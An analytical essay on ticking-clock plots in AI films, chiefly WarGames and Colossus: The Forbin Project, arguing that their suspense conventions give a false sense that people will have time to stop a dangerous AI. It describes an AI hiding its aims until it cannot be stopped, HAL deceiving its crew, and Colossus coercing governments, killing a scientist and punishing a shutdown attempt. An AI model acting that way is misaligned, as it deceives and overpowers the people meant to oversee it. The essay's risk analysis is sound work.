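# Countdown plots in AI films and the assumption that people will have time to act

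## How a countdown plot works and what it assumes

In *Mercy*, a science-fiction thriller released in American cinemas in January 2026, Los Angeles detective Chris Raven wakes up in an electric chair, and an AI judge tells him he has 90 minutes to prove he did not kill his wife. Courts in the film's near future have no lawyers or juries, so Raven must build his own defence from doorbell-camera footage, social-media accounts and everyone's other digital records. Lindsey Bahr, who reviewed the film for the Associated Press, noted that a countdown clock stays on screen for most of it and said the clock mainly reminded her how much of the film was left.

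In a countdown plot, which screenwriters also call a ticking-clock plot, the characters must finish the main action before a deadline that they and the audience know. *Mercy* has one, as do many films about dangerous AI. In *WarGames* (1983) a military computer hunts for the launch codes of the American nuclear arsenal while a teenager tries to stop it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) a defence computer sets the deadlines and the humans lose, but in these films somebody usually acts just in time.

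The danger in such a story is a legible crisis, meaning that the people who must act can see that it exists, what causes it and how long they have. Raven learns all of this from the judge. He then has a window for intervention, the time between when people recognise a danger and when they can no longer prevent the harm. His window lasts 90 minutes, and a clock shows him how much is left.

Much of the imagery non-specialists have of AI risk comes from films. In the week in 2023 when leading researchers warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence, a British television presenter told one of them that he had no experience of the subject and thought of the Terminator and Skynet, the military AI in the same films. The BBC's *AI threats* reports this exchange, and also reports that the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the warning, had itself used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate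 one of its disaster scenarios. So it matters what the films assume about time, and understanding that requires understanding how a deadline affects an audience.

### How a deadline produces suspense

Alfred Hitchcock gave the best-known explanation of how a countdown plot works. Hitchcock Zone's *Alfred Hitchcock at the AFI Seminar roundtable* has one version, which he told at the American Film Institute in August 1972. In it, four people sit at a table and have a very dull five-minute conversation about baseball. A bomb goes off, and the audience gets ten seconds of shock. If the audience knows beforehand that there is a bomb under the table and that it will explode in five minutes, it can hardly stand the same conversation, because it wants the four people to stop talking about baseball and look under the table.

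Hitchcock also told the bomb story to the French director François Truffaut, this time with a clock on the set. The clock shows a quarter to one, and the bomb will explode at one. In the version reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hitchcock's Bomb Theory* (2023), telling the audience about the bomb replaces fifteen seconds of surprise with fifteen minutes of suspense. Hitchcock concluded that a director should inform the public whenever possible. A forum post, *alfred hitchcock explains surprise vs suspense to francois truffaut*, includes his exception, which is that the director may keep the secret when the unexpected ending is itself the high point of the story.

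The same scene can be dull or unbearable depending only on what the audience knows. Hitchcock distinguished sharply between suspense, which he considered an emotional process, and mystery, which he considered an intellectual one. He had no patience with films in which a third of the running time passes before the viewer understands what the characters are doing. If a film's AI hides its plans from everybody, including the audience, the director gets a mystery followed by a single shock. To create suspense, the director has to reveal the danger early, regardless of what a real machine would do.

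A countdown plot also goes further than Hitchcock's scene at the table, where the four talkers never hear of the bomb and the audience can only worry for them. In a countdown plot, the characters know about the deadline too, and somebody on screen tries to do what the audience wants done.

Knowing the time limit is not enough to create suspense, because a viewer who expects the hero to disarm the bomb with ten minutes to spare has little to worry about. The American philosopher Noël Carroll proposed in his book *The Philosophy of Horror* that suspense arises when a scene leaves open a question with two opposed outcomes, of which "one is morally correct but unlikely and the other is evil and likely" (quoted in the 2006 blog post *narrative structure and suspense*). The film historian David Bordwell, in *This is your brain on movies, maybe*, called Carroll's theory the most influential current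 one and applied it to Hitchcock's *Notorious*. Two spies, Alicia and Devlin, are searching a wine cellar during a party. The champagne upstairs is running out, and when it does the host will come down for more. The viewer feels suspense because the spies are good and will probably fail. A villain who will probably fail does not create this effect, and neither does a hero who will probably succeed.

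With a deadline, any delay lowers the hero's chances. Suppose she has fifteen minutes to defuse a bomb and the job takes five, which leaves ten to spare. Finding the key to a locked door takes six minutes, and cutting a dummy wire uses up three more. She now has one minute to spare, and the audience has watched the other nine go. The bomb is no bigger and the villain has not come back. Any obstacle that takes time, even a stuck lift, has the same effect.

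The psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins have a somewhat different theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* treats as the standard account. They say suspense combines fear of a bad outcome, hope for a good one and uncertainty about which will happen. On that view, suspense should peak when the stakes are high and the outcome is very uncertain, whereas Carroll's theory requires the good outcome to be unlikely. Makers of countdown films write as though Carroll were right, lowering the hero's chances until the last few seconds.

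The countdown then ends in a rescue, which Hitchcock thought the audience had to have. If a director makes viewers tense and gives them no relief, they get angry, and if he makes them wait too long, they start to giggle to relieve the tension themselves. He learned this from *Sabotage* (1936), in which a boy unknowingly carries a bomb across London and dies when it explodes. He told the 1972 seminar that he had made an error in that film and never repeated it.

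The last-minute rescue is older than Hitchcock. *Birth of a Nation* and its contemporaries already used it, and the course notes *Time in Melodrama* describe its appeal as the hope "that it may not be too late". The notes also make a point relevant to AI, that melodrama locates virtue in private individuals and their heroic acts, whereas the Soviet director Sergei Eisenstein wanted to locate it in revolution and change. A countdown suits individual heroism because it is long enough for one person to cut a wire but too short for a legislature to act.

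Most people who buy a ticket to a countdown film know that the hero will make it, and some have seen the film before, yet they still feel suspense. Carroll (2010), in *The Paradox of Suspense*, says that he has watched *King Kong* at least fifty times and still feels the tug at certain moments. If suspense requires uncertainty, this should not happen. Carroll's solution is that viewers need only entertain the thought that things might go wrong, just as a person behind a safe railing on a mountaintop can feel afraid by picturing the fall. Bordwell's hunch is that much of the effect comes from quick, low-level responses to ominous music, fast cutting and close-ups of frightened faces, which do not depend on what the viewer remembers. He reports feeling real suspense at *United 93*, a film about one of the hijacked flights of 11 September 2001, though he knew how it would end. The Stanford entry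 lists other solutions.

Carroll and Bordwell both hold that a viewer can feel rescue slipping away while knowing that it will arrive. The improbability in Carroll's definition therefore exists only within the story. Across such films, the bomb almost never kills the hero. We would need experiments, not just the theory of suspense, to learn whether viewers come away with a sense that disaster is close or that someone always gets there in time.

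The philosopher Aaron Smuts argues that suspense comes from wanting to affect an imminent event and being unable to, and that uncertainty has nothing to do with it. In Hitchcock's *Rear Window*, a man with binoculars sees a murderer come home while the man's girlfriend is still searching the murderer's flat. Like the audience, he can do nothing about it. Smuts adds that people who are actively working toward an outcome feel no suspense, even when the stakes are high. If he is right, suspense is how a crisis feels to spectators, and someone who knows AI danger only from thrillers has felt it only as a spectator.

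In his Stanford entry, Smuts acknowledges weaknesses in his theory. In a scene in *Michael Clayton*, two killers try to fit a tracking device in the hero's car as he walks back toward it. The scene is very tense, but it is hard to name a desire of the viewer's that it frustrates. Smuts also never fully explains why the event has to be near, though he suggests in the entry that near events provoke much stronger desires than distant ones. If so, a danger that might arrive in two years or in twenty would grip almost nobody, however great it was, and a screenwriter who wanted to make a thriller about it would have to invent a date.

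### What a deadline does for the writer

Writers also use deadlines for reasons that have little to do with fear. Bordwell and the film scholar Kristin Thompson spent years studying the norms of Hollywood storytelling, and Bordwell (2007), in *Anatomy of the Action Picture*, lists deadlines as one of five. Under the other four, characters pursue goals, there are usually two plotlines, including a romance, the film falls into parts of about 25 to 35 minutes with a shorter climax, and causes planted early have their effects late. Deadlines can govern any portion of a film and are, in his words, "virtually mandatory at the Climax".

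His worked example is *Mission: Impossible III* (2006). The agent Ethan Hunt and his team rescue a young colleague, Lindsey Farris, and discover an explosive capsule in her head. Hunt tries to disable it by stopping her heart and then reviving her, but time runs out and she dies, about 25 minutes into the film. Later the arms dealer Owen Davian kidnaps Hunt's wife Julia and gives Hunt 48 hours to find an object called the Rabbit's Foot. Two hours remain when Hunt's team breaks into a skyscraper in Shanghai. In the climax Hunt has a capsule in his own head and hears that he has perhaps four minutes. Julia, who is a doctor, stops his heart and revives him.

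These deadlines show what a countdown does for a story. Having 48 hours to find an object gives Hunt a task and puts the scenes in order, since each one leaves him less time than the one before. The limits also shrink from days to hours to minutes. The deadline Hunt misses comes early, and Farris's death shows that the capsule kills and that time can run out in this film. The bad outcome therefore looks likely when it threatens Hunt, as Carroll's account requires. The audience learns the remedy from Farris's death too. A countdown also lets viewers tell roughly when the story will end. In *Mercy*, which has a clock on the screen, they can tell almost to the minute, as Bahr unhappily discovered.

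Bordwell's statement that deadlines turn up surprisingly often in Hollywood films of every genre is an expert's impression, not a count, and his essay analyses a single film. Thompson's book has a wider base. She examined several dozen films made after 1960 and analysed ten of them closely. In *Beyond the Blockbuster*, the introduction to his own book on the period, Bordwell argues that the storytelling principles of the studio era, which he dates from 1917, have survived the arrival of the blockbuster. Other scholars disagree, and see the big action films since the 1970s as loose strings of chases and explosions with little plot. Bordwell answers that the chases are themselves small stories, each with a goal, an obstacle, a change of method and often a deadline.

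He also insists that a norm is a preferred option and not a law, so the maker of an AI film does not have to include a countdown. But even if he is only partly right, AI is not needed to explain the countdown, because a writer would use one just as readily in a film about a kidnapping.

### The four assumptions

When a screenwriter does put a countdown into a story about a dangerous machine, four assumptions come along with it.

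- There is an alarm. For real AI risk this would mean that governments, companies and the public will recognise a dangerous system as dangerous while they can still do something about it.
- There is a known deadline. For real AI risk this would mean that people will know how many months or years they have and can plan to finish the necessary work in that time.
- There is a means of stopping the machine. For real AI risk this would mean that somebody will have a switch, a password or some other method that still works on the day they need it.
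- The opponent leaves time. For real AI risk this would mean that a system which has turned against people will act slowly enough for them to respond.

All four of these follow from what suspense requires, so a screenwriter can adopt them without holding any opinion about computers. The alarm follows Hitchcock's rule that the audience must be informed, and the deadline serves the same purpose as the clock on his set. There has to be a way to stop the machine because Carroll's good outcome must be unlikely but possible, and viewers with no hope would feel dread instead of suspense. The opponent has to leave time because a machine that won in a second would leave no room for obstacles.

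These assumptions could still be true. Some real dangers have had deadlines, and the year 2000 computer bug had an exact one. But the appearance of these assumptions in many films is not evidence for them, because filmmakers would have made the same choices even if real AI systems gave no warning.

Most arguments about AI catastrophe concern loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or a society run by such systems. Correcting a system means changing how it behaves, and stopping it means switching it off and having it stay off. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is the familiar example of losing control of a single system. When the astronauts decide to disconnect it, it deceives them and kills most of them. *WALL-E* shows a whole society losing control. The Center for AI Safety used that film to illustrate what it calls enfeeblement,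 in which humanity comes to depend completely on machines. The people in the film can barely stand up unaided. A society could reach that state without a battle, and nobody could name the day it happened. Loss of control also does not require a machine that intends to harm anyone. Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher interviewed by the BBC, thought an accident more likely, in which attackers release an AI system to make a little money and then find that they cannot control it.

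Loss of control also separates the last chance to intervene from the disaster itself, while countdown films tend to put the two at the same moment. Hitchcock's bomb explodes at one o'clock. If clearing the room takes three minutes, the last chance to save everyone is at 12:57, and the conversation about baseball continues after it is already too late for some of the people at the table. Films hide this gap by letting the hero cut the wire in the final second. With an AI system, the chance to intervene ends when people lose control, and the visible harm might follow a day or years later.

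The contrary argument is that a real AI catastrophe might lack the things that make a countdown possible. There may be no agreed alarm, because the evidence could build up gradually while experts dispute each piece of it. Nothing would then serve as what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a fire alarm, a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once. There may be no known date, because nobody can say beforehand which system will be the one that matters, or when. And there may be no moment when the machine reveals itself. A system able to take control would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, and a society that slid into dependence on AI would have no such moment at all. None of this is certain. A system might give itself away while it was still weak, or cause a smaller accident first, which would alert people without telling them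 when a catastrophe would come.

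## WarGames: how its countdown works

In *WarGames*, which later helped prompt a directive on computer security from President Reagan, a computer nearly destroys the world without wishing anyone harm. WOPR (War Operation Plan Response) simulates nuclear wars all day at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. When a teenager asks it for a game, it keeps playing after he stops. The film has several countdowns, but the decision that makes the disaster possible comes before any of them starts.

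### The decision without a deadline

In the opening scene, two Air Force officers in an underground missile silo receive an order to launch, which requires both to turn a key. The captain wants to confirm the order by telephone first and does not turn his key, even when his deputy points a gun at him. The order turns out to be a drill, and 22 percent of the crews who received it failed to launch, according to an older version of Wikipedia's *WarGames*. John McKittrick, the engineer who runs NORAD's computers, decides that the crews are the weak part of the system and proposes to "take the men out of the loop", as quoted by FunTrivia. General Beringer, the commander, objects but loses the argument, and engineers wire the silos directly to NORAD.

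Viewers disagree about how much control the officials gave WOPR. In Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* (2024), student Hope Trampski says that NORAD had removed the need for human approval. A commenter on *War Games* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, answers a similar claim by saying that the new system still launched only on human authority. Contributors to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / WarGames* name two remaining safeguards, a ten-character launch code and a rule that missiles can launch only if the general has ordered DEFCON 1, the highest US alert level. The view that safeguards remained fits the plot better, because WOPR would not need to fool the general or hunt for a code if it could launch the missiles on its own.

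The officials kept the decision to start a war in human hands and removed only the people who carried it out. The drill that seems to support this change was itself a false order, and 78 percent of the crews would have obeyed it. The other 22 percent, whom McKittrick counted as failures, were the only people in the exercise who would have stopped a mistaken war. A crew in a silo can also answer a telephone, which matters at the end of the film.

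The officials have no deadline for deciding whether to replace the missile captains with a computer. They could take another year, or run a second drill to find out why the captains hesitated. This is the easiest point at which to prevent everything that follows, but they make the decision before the film's hero appears. Nothing warns them of the danger, except perhaps General Beringer's objection.

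### From the first alert to the launch code

David Lightman, a Seattle high-school student, has his computer dial every number in Sunnyvale, California, to find a company that makes games. One number reaches WOPR instead. He gets in by guessing the password "Joshua", the name of the dead son of Stephen Falken, the scientist who wrote its software. He picks Global Thermonuclear War from a list of games, takes the Soviet side and begins aiming missiles at American cities.

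At NORAD, the screens show Soviet missiles on their way. The officers believe they have minutes to respond, while David, who caused the alert, is enjoying himself and knows nothing about it. The alert ends because his mother calls him downstairs and he switches off his computer. He learns what he did from the television news.

The next deadline is the most exact in the film, and for a long time David is the only person who knows it. He discovers that the game is still running when WOPR telephones his house. The FBI then arrests him and takes him to NORAD, where he is briefly alone at McKittrick's terminal and asks WOPR whether it is still playing. In the dialogue quoted by Movie Mistakes, WOPR replies that it should reach DEFCON 1 and release its missiles in 28 hours, and offers to show him some projected kill ratios. David asks whether this is a game or real, and WOPR asks what the difference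 is.

David now knows about the danger and its date, but nobody believes him. McKittrick suspects that he works for the Soviets. David escapes and reaches the island off Oregon where Falken lives under another name, but Falken thinks nuclear war is inevitable and a telephone call pointless. The last ferry has gone and David cannot swim, which is an obstacle with only 28 hours left on the countdown.

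Meanwhile, WOPR feeds NORAD false reports of Soviet bombers and submarines, and General Beringer raises the alert level in response. Everyone in the war room can see the DEFCON number, but it only indicates how ready their own forces are and gives no date. It changes only when a person orders it to, so Beringer is advancing this countdown himself. He sees the danger clearly but is wrong about its cause.

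Then the screens show a full Soviet first strike, with hundreds of missiles and a countdown to impact. Beringer prepares to retaliate. Falken, who has changed his mind and flown David back to Colorado, tells Beringer that the attack makes no sense and asks him to wait. They stay on the line with three bases that the missiles should hit: Elmendorf in Alaska, Grand Forks in North Dakota and Loring in Maine. The moment of impact passes, and the bases report that they are unharmed.

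This scene is unusual for a countdown film because the right choice was to let the deadline pass without acting. Launching before then would have started the war. Waiting was still a risk, because if the missiles had been real, Beringer would have lost much of what he meant to retaliate with.

He moves to call off the retaliation, and WOPR, which has not yet won, starts trying to find the launch code on its own. Pat Healy, McKittrick's assistant, works out that it will succeed in 5.3 minutes. For the first time, everyone in the room knows what the real danger is, what is causing it and how long they have.

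David and Falken try to log in and stop the game, but the system refuses them. They get WOPR to play tic-tac-toe, first against David and then against itself. Two careful players always draw, and WOPR's games against itself keep ending in draws. It then goes through its nuclear scenarios, of which the older Wikipedia article lists 156, and none has a winner. It gives up control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

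WOPR finds the complete launch code before it runs through the scenarios. The people in the room have therefore missed their deadline, and they survive because the machine checks whether it can win before it fires. Of the four assumptions behind countdown plots, the ending depends most on an opponent that leaves people time to act.

### Why nobody can unplug the machine

"Just unplug the goddamn thing!" Beringer says, as transcribed in Box Office Bounties 1983's *WarGames* (2014). McKittrick answers that the computers in the silos would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, carry out their last instructions and launch their missiles.

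Engineers call a system like this fail-deadly because it attacks when it breaks. The design is meant to deter a Soviet first strike. Soviet planners might be tempted to strike if they believed that destroying NORAD in the first minute would prevent any American reply, but they would have less reason to if the silos fired whenever they lost contact. The silo computers can't distinguish a bombed NORAD from an unplugged one, however, so unplugging it would also launch the missiles.

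The blogger at Computational Complexity would have unplugged the computers in the silos instead, but notes that this "wouldn't have kept the movie going". The film addresses this when Beringer asks about disarming the missiles and Healy tells him that there are over a thousand. Disarming them all in 5.3 minutes would mean getting through more than three silos every second. If crews had still been underground, one telephone order could have told them all at once not to turn their keys, and they would have needed no time to obey it.

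Lowering the alert level should also prevent a launch, because the system rejects launch codes below DEFCON 1. Beringer's staff try this, but according to TV Tropes it fails because Beringer had earlier told an operator to lock out further changes, when he thought the attack was real and could no longer be stopped.

People had closed off each way of stopping the countdown for their own reasons, so WOPR did not have to defend itself against being switched off. McKittrick wanted missiles that would certainly launch, somebody wanted them to launch even after a successful attack on headquarters, and Beringer wanted nobody to interfere with a retaliation he believed in.

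### Guessing the launch code

Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) gives the code as CPE1704TKS. It has ten characters, and if each can be any capital letter or digit, there are 36 possibilities for each.

WOPR finds the launch code one character at a time. According to Movie Mistakes' *WarGames*, one character locks and WOPR searches for the remaining nine, then another locks, and so on. Each character takes at most 36 guesses, so all ten take at most 10 × 36 = 360. If WOPR tried the same character in every place at once, 36 guesses would be enough.

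A real lock of this kind accepts or rejects the code as a whole. CPE1704TKR is then exactly as wrong as AAAAAAAAAA, and the guesser must search

36 × 36 × … × 36 (ten times) = 36¹⁰ = 3,656,158,440,062,976

codes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. (A poster in the forum thread *'War Games' mainframe's speed?* arrives at 3.76 quadrillion, which is the total when every code shorter than ten characters is added in.) To get through them all in 5.3 minutes, WOPR would have to make about 11.5 trillion guesses a second. The fastest supercomputers of 1983 managed some hundreds of millions of arithmetic operations in that time. At a billion guesses a second, which is generous, the full search would take 42 days.

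The film's lock creates the opposite problem, because it makes WOPR implausibly slow. Making 360 guesses in 5.3 minutes means making slightly more than one a second, which a person with a keyboard could nearly match. In another forum thread, *Cliche*, a software engineer complains that WOPR seems to need about half a minute for the last character alone. He is working from memory, but his figure is close to the average of 32 seconds for each of the ten characters. He calls the digit-by-digit search a plot device to add tension.

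In WarGames, WOPR finds the launch code one character at a time, which adds tension and also makes the countdown possible. Healy can say "5.3 minutes" only because some characters have already locked and she can extrapolate from the rate. If the code could only be accepted or rejected as a whole, she would see a stream of rejected codes and no sign of progress. She could calculate an outer limit if WOPR worked through the list without repeating itself, but the right code would be as likely to turn up in the first second as in the last.

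McKittrick says that the machine is sending "random numbers" to the silos. If the guesses were truly random and the machine kept no record of its failures, the search would have no maximum length. At a billion guesses a second, the expected wait would be 42 days at the start and still 42 days after 41 days without success, so nothing on the screen could show that the machine was getting close.

Commonplace Facts also repeats an expert's claim that for over 15 years the code on real American missiles was much weaker than the film's. In the usual version of the story, the code was eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied. A machine counting upward from zero would find such a code on its first try, leaving no time to intervene.

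Some real computer systems have allowed a password to be discovered piece by piece. Tenex, an operating system of the 1970s, checked passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. By choosing where in the computer's memory to place a guess, an attacker could tell how far the check had got, and so work out the password character by character, much as WOPR does. Programmers regarded this as a serious bug. The film's countdown depends on the silos having the same bug and on the results being displayed on a wall.

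### The clock that comes from physics

The minutes to impact on NORAD's screens are the exception, because nuclear warning does give a short window of known length. A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space on an arc. To cover the roughly 10,000 kilometres between the American and Soviet missile fields, it must travel at about seven kilometres a second, and the trip takes about half an hour. The attacker cannot shorten the trip much. More speed at the same launch angle would carry the warhead past the target, and a flatter path saves some minutes but reduces accuracy and payload. A missile from a submarine near the coast travels a shorter distance and may arrive in ten or fifteen minutes.

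Satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, so the defender learns of the attack near the start of the flight and can calculate when the missiles will land. But within the same half hour, officers must check the warning, reach the president and leave time for an order to get to the silos. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation.

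Three false alarms around the time of the film show what people did with such minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. For about six minutes, officers treated the attack as possible. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not on board. Meanwhile, NORAD's staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

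On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then filled again, this time with land-based missiles, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The numbers jumped about and differed between command posts, which was a large part of why the officers concluded they were false. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

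Gates also tells of a night when an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report about 220 Soviet missiles, and then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. He had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Accounts usually link the story to the alarm of June 1980, but the date is uncertain.

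*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983, three years to the day after that alarm. On 26 September of the same year, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Ground radar could not confirm or refute the report until any warheads rose above the horizon, perhaps a quarter of an hour after launch. By his own account, Petrov took about five minutes to tell his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. He also admitted that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

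In both American cases people settled the matter as Beringer does, by asking a source that did not depend on their own screens. Petrov had no such source in time and had to judge from what he knew of American strategy. NORAD and Strategic Air Command were separate organisations with separate equipment, so one could contradict the other. Box Office Bounties 1983 notes that the real NORAD only detected threats, while Strategic Air Command handled the response. WOPR does both jobs, which is why David and Falken have to get the general to trust a telephone more than his computer.

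The known deadline limited how long these people could look for the truth and put pressure on them to act before the checks were finished. It did not help any of them find the truth. We also know about these alarms because they ended well, so they are poor evidence of how often such alarms would end well.

None of the three involved an AI, but each had the same countdown as the film. A training tape, a cheap chip and some clouds each gave somebody a few minutes to decide, because the time available depended on the flight time of the missiles people thought they saw. TCM places *WarGames* among the anti-nuclear films of its year, next to *Testament*, about a family after a nuclear war, and the fear in *WarGames* does come from nuclear war. WOPR itself adds only the 28 hours, which it announces when asked, and the 5.3 minutes, which depend on a broken lock. If the same program ran a bank or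 a chemical plant and did not reveal its plans, David would have no deadline to race against, though the machine might be just as dangerous.

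## Colossus: The Forbin Project: countdowns that the humans lose

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, which Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the computer wins, unlike the one in *WarGames* thirteen years later, which gives up before it destroys anything. Colossus sets almost every deadline, and the humans can meet one only by obeying. Their own plans, which have much longer schedules, fail. Their best chance to stop the machine passes in the opening scene, when nobody is worried about it.

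### Switching it on

Charles Forbin, who designed the defence computer Colossus, walks alone through a vast installation inside the Rocky Mountains and turns on its systems with a remote control. According to Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus Computer Center*, a review of the scene's design, he then crosses a drawbridge over a moat, closes a massive door behind him, withdraws the bridge and presses a red button that floods the moat with radiation. According to Speculative Identities' *Colossus*, the radiation comes from the computer's own nuclear reactor, which also supplies its power. Nobody outside can cut the electricity or survive going in.

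The President then makes a televised speech, which Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) reproduces. He announces that Colossus has been responsible for the defence of the free world since three o'clock that morning. It will decide alone whether an attack is coming, and will choose and launch the weapons. The public learns of the handover several hours after it happened.

Colossus soon displays a message saying there is another system. The Soviet government announces that it will activate its own defence computer, Guardian, at 11 p.m. Moscow time the next day. Colossus then demands a link to Guardian.

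Forbin's team tests whether they are still in charge of Colossus. In the dialogue that Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) transcribes, they reason that if the computer is still under their control, an order they ignore will wait in its queue and reappear every half hour. Forbin tells Colossus that it will not get the link and must not repeat the request. Half an hour passes without another message, and the team members conclude that they are still in charge. But a machine that had decided to wait would also have stayed silent, so the test could not show whether Colossus was obeying them.

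The President allows the link anyway, to find out what Guardian can do. The two computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus within an hour and go on to a language that no human can read. The American and Soviet leaders fear that the machines are trading secrets and agree to cut the link.

### Three deadlines

Colossus demands that the link be restored. One American argument for refusing is that giving in now would make it ten or twenty times harder to take a firm stand later. This is sound reasoning about any window for intervention, but Colossus already controls the American missiles. The President refuses, and Colossus replies "Action will be taken", without saying what action or when.

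Colossus launches a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The two governments now have only until the missiles land to restore the link. The Americans restore their side, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets say they are trying to reconnect, but they are too late, and the American missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town.

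Both governments lie about the crisis. The Soviets report a meteorite and as many as six thousand casualties. The President says that a missile test went wrong and that Colossus safely intercepted the missile. So only the officials involved understand what happened, while the public hears what sounds like evidence that the new system works.

The next ultimatum leads to the death of Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin. Forbin flies to Rome to meet him in secret while they can still talk without the machines listening. Colossus demands to know where Forbin is, and his staff tell it. The computers then order Forbin home and order Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, threatening to destroy Moscow if they refuse. The agents shoot him before he and Forbin can speak. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), when Forbin asks why, Colossus answers that Forbin's presence makes Kuprin redundant.

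*Evil AI @ The Movies*, a page on a University of Southern California website, reduces Colossus's strategy to one rule: "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The page's joke is that a much stupider computer could have done as well. The threat works mainly because the time limit is short. Nobody can disarm an arsenal in half an hour, but people can reconnect a cable or shoot a man in that time, so obeying is the only option they have time for.

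Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* calls the first deadline unreasonable, since the Soviets were trying to comply and thousands of people died anyway. The deadline is unreasonable as a punishment, but it makes a grim kind of sense as a way of ruling people, because everyone now knows that trying to comply is not enough. Nobody tests the later threat to Moscow.

Near the end, Colossus sets a third deadline without needing to make a threat. It tells Forbin that all commercial television and radio in the world will be tied into its communication system by ten o'clock on Friday, and by Friday they are.

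### The three-year plan

The humans' own plans move much more slowly. Colossus watches Forbin constantly, with cameras throughout his home. Forbin persuades it that he needs private time with a woman, and presents his colleague Cleo Markham as his mistress so that she can carry messages to the rest of the team. The conspirators can plan for only a few hours a week, during time that Colossus has agreed to.

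Forbin proposes disarming Colossus's missiles because he sees no hope of attacking the computer itself. It has grown too powerful to overload, and his team spent eleven thousand man-years making it impenetrable. Whenever a missile comes up for servicing, technicians will replace the trigger in its warhead with a dummy that Colossus cannot tell from a real one. The missile will still fly, but the warhead will not explode. With the American and Soviet governments working together, the job should take three years.

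The plan takes three years, and Colossus needed about half an hour to get its link back. The plan also achieves very little until it is nearly finished, because a machine with a few live warheads can still threaten a few cities. And it has to stay secret throughout. Suppose crews must alter 1,000 missiles, each swap has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping notice, and one discovery exposes the scheme. The chance that every swap escapes notice is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If the chance for each swap is 99 percent, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

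These odds hold only if Colossus gets no better at noticing deception. Its computing power had already grown about two-hundredfold before it spoke to Guardian, and the conspirators know that the machine they plan to fool gets smarter every day.

Then Colossus appears to help them. It announces that it has merged with Guardian and orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that Colossus can launch missiles but cannot aim them, so crews will have to realign and service every warhead by hand. Swapping the triggers was going to take three years because it followed the maintenance schedule. Now that crews must visit every missile, they can swap the triggers on the same visit and finish much sooner. The first swaps seem to go unnoticed. The President says that without its weapons Colossus is only a souped-up adding machine,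 and people begin to talk about winning.

They are working inside an operation that the machine ordered, and by this time it has had cameras and microphones installed in the missile silos.

Meanwhile the programmers try the approach that Forbin had ruled out. During routine maintenance they feed Colossus an ordinary-looking test program that they hope will overload it. Colossus detects the attempt at once. During a game of chess, it tells Forbin that the men who organised the attempt are being executed. Their bodies lie where he can see them for twenty-four hours.

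Work on the triggers continues until Friday's broadcast, when Colossus introduces itself to the world as World Control and offers humanity peace on its own terms. It then says of the two governments' attempt to obstruct it, "I have allowed this sabotage to continue until now," and detonates one warhead in an American silo and another in a Soviet one, killing the crews who are changing the triggers.

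So the conspirators could not tell from their progress whether Colossus had missed the swaps or had seen them and was waiting to respond. Forbin's team had the same problem with the half hour of silence. In *WarGames*, Healy could watch the launch code filling in and work out how much time was left, but Forbin's side had no such display. Colossus also had a good reason to wait, because an early punishment would have frightened a few technicians and officials, while this one reached everybody with a television.

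### When the window closed

The officials recognise the danger when the missiles launch, or at the earliest when Colossus answers the President's refusal. By then they have no way into the mountain and no control over the weapons, so they cannot stop Colossus once they know what is wrong.

Sci-fi Interfaces argues that Colossus is uncontrollable from the moment Forbin turns it on, and that its builders should have given it a panic button. They left one out on purpose. A Soviet agent might also reach a switch meant for the President, or a frightened President might use it during an attack, and either possibility would weaken the deterrent. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the novel in 1967, quoted its claim that "no human being can touch Colossus". This is a selling point at the White House. McKittrick sells WOPR in much the same way in *WarGames*, although he leaves the decision to go to war with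 the President.

No alarm sounds at the switch-on. The only warning in the scene is a label on Forbin's remote control, DANGER RADIATION, which refers to the moat. At the party afterwards, Forbin steals a White House ashtray at his team's request. The President tells his guests that the buck, which Truman said stopped with him, will now stop with Colossus. When someone asks whether the machine can think creatively, Forbin says no.

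Arguably, people had a little longer to act. Sci-fi Interfaces asks why Forbin never uses the same remote control to reopen the mountain, and why the army does not lay siege to it. The film gives no good answer to the first question. A siege would probably have led Colossus to destroy a city, since it could launch at the first sign of troops. If the remote control would have worked, Forbin could have gone back in during part of the first day, but he had no reason to because the machine was doing what he had built it to do.

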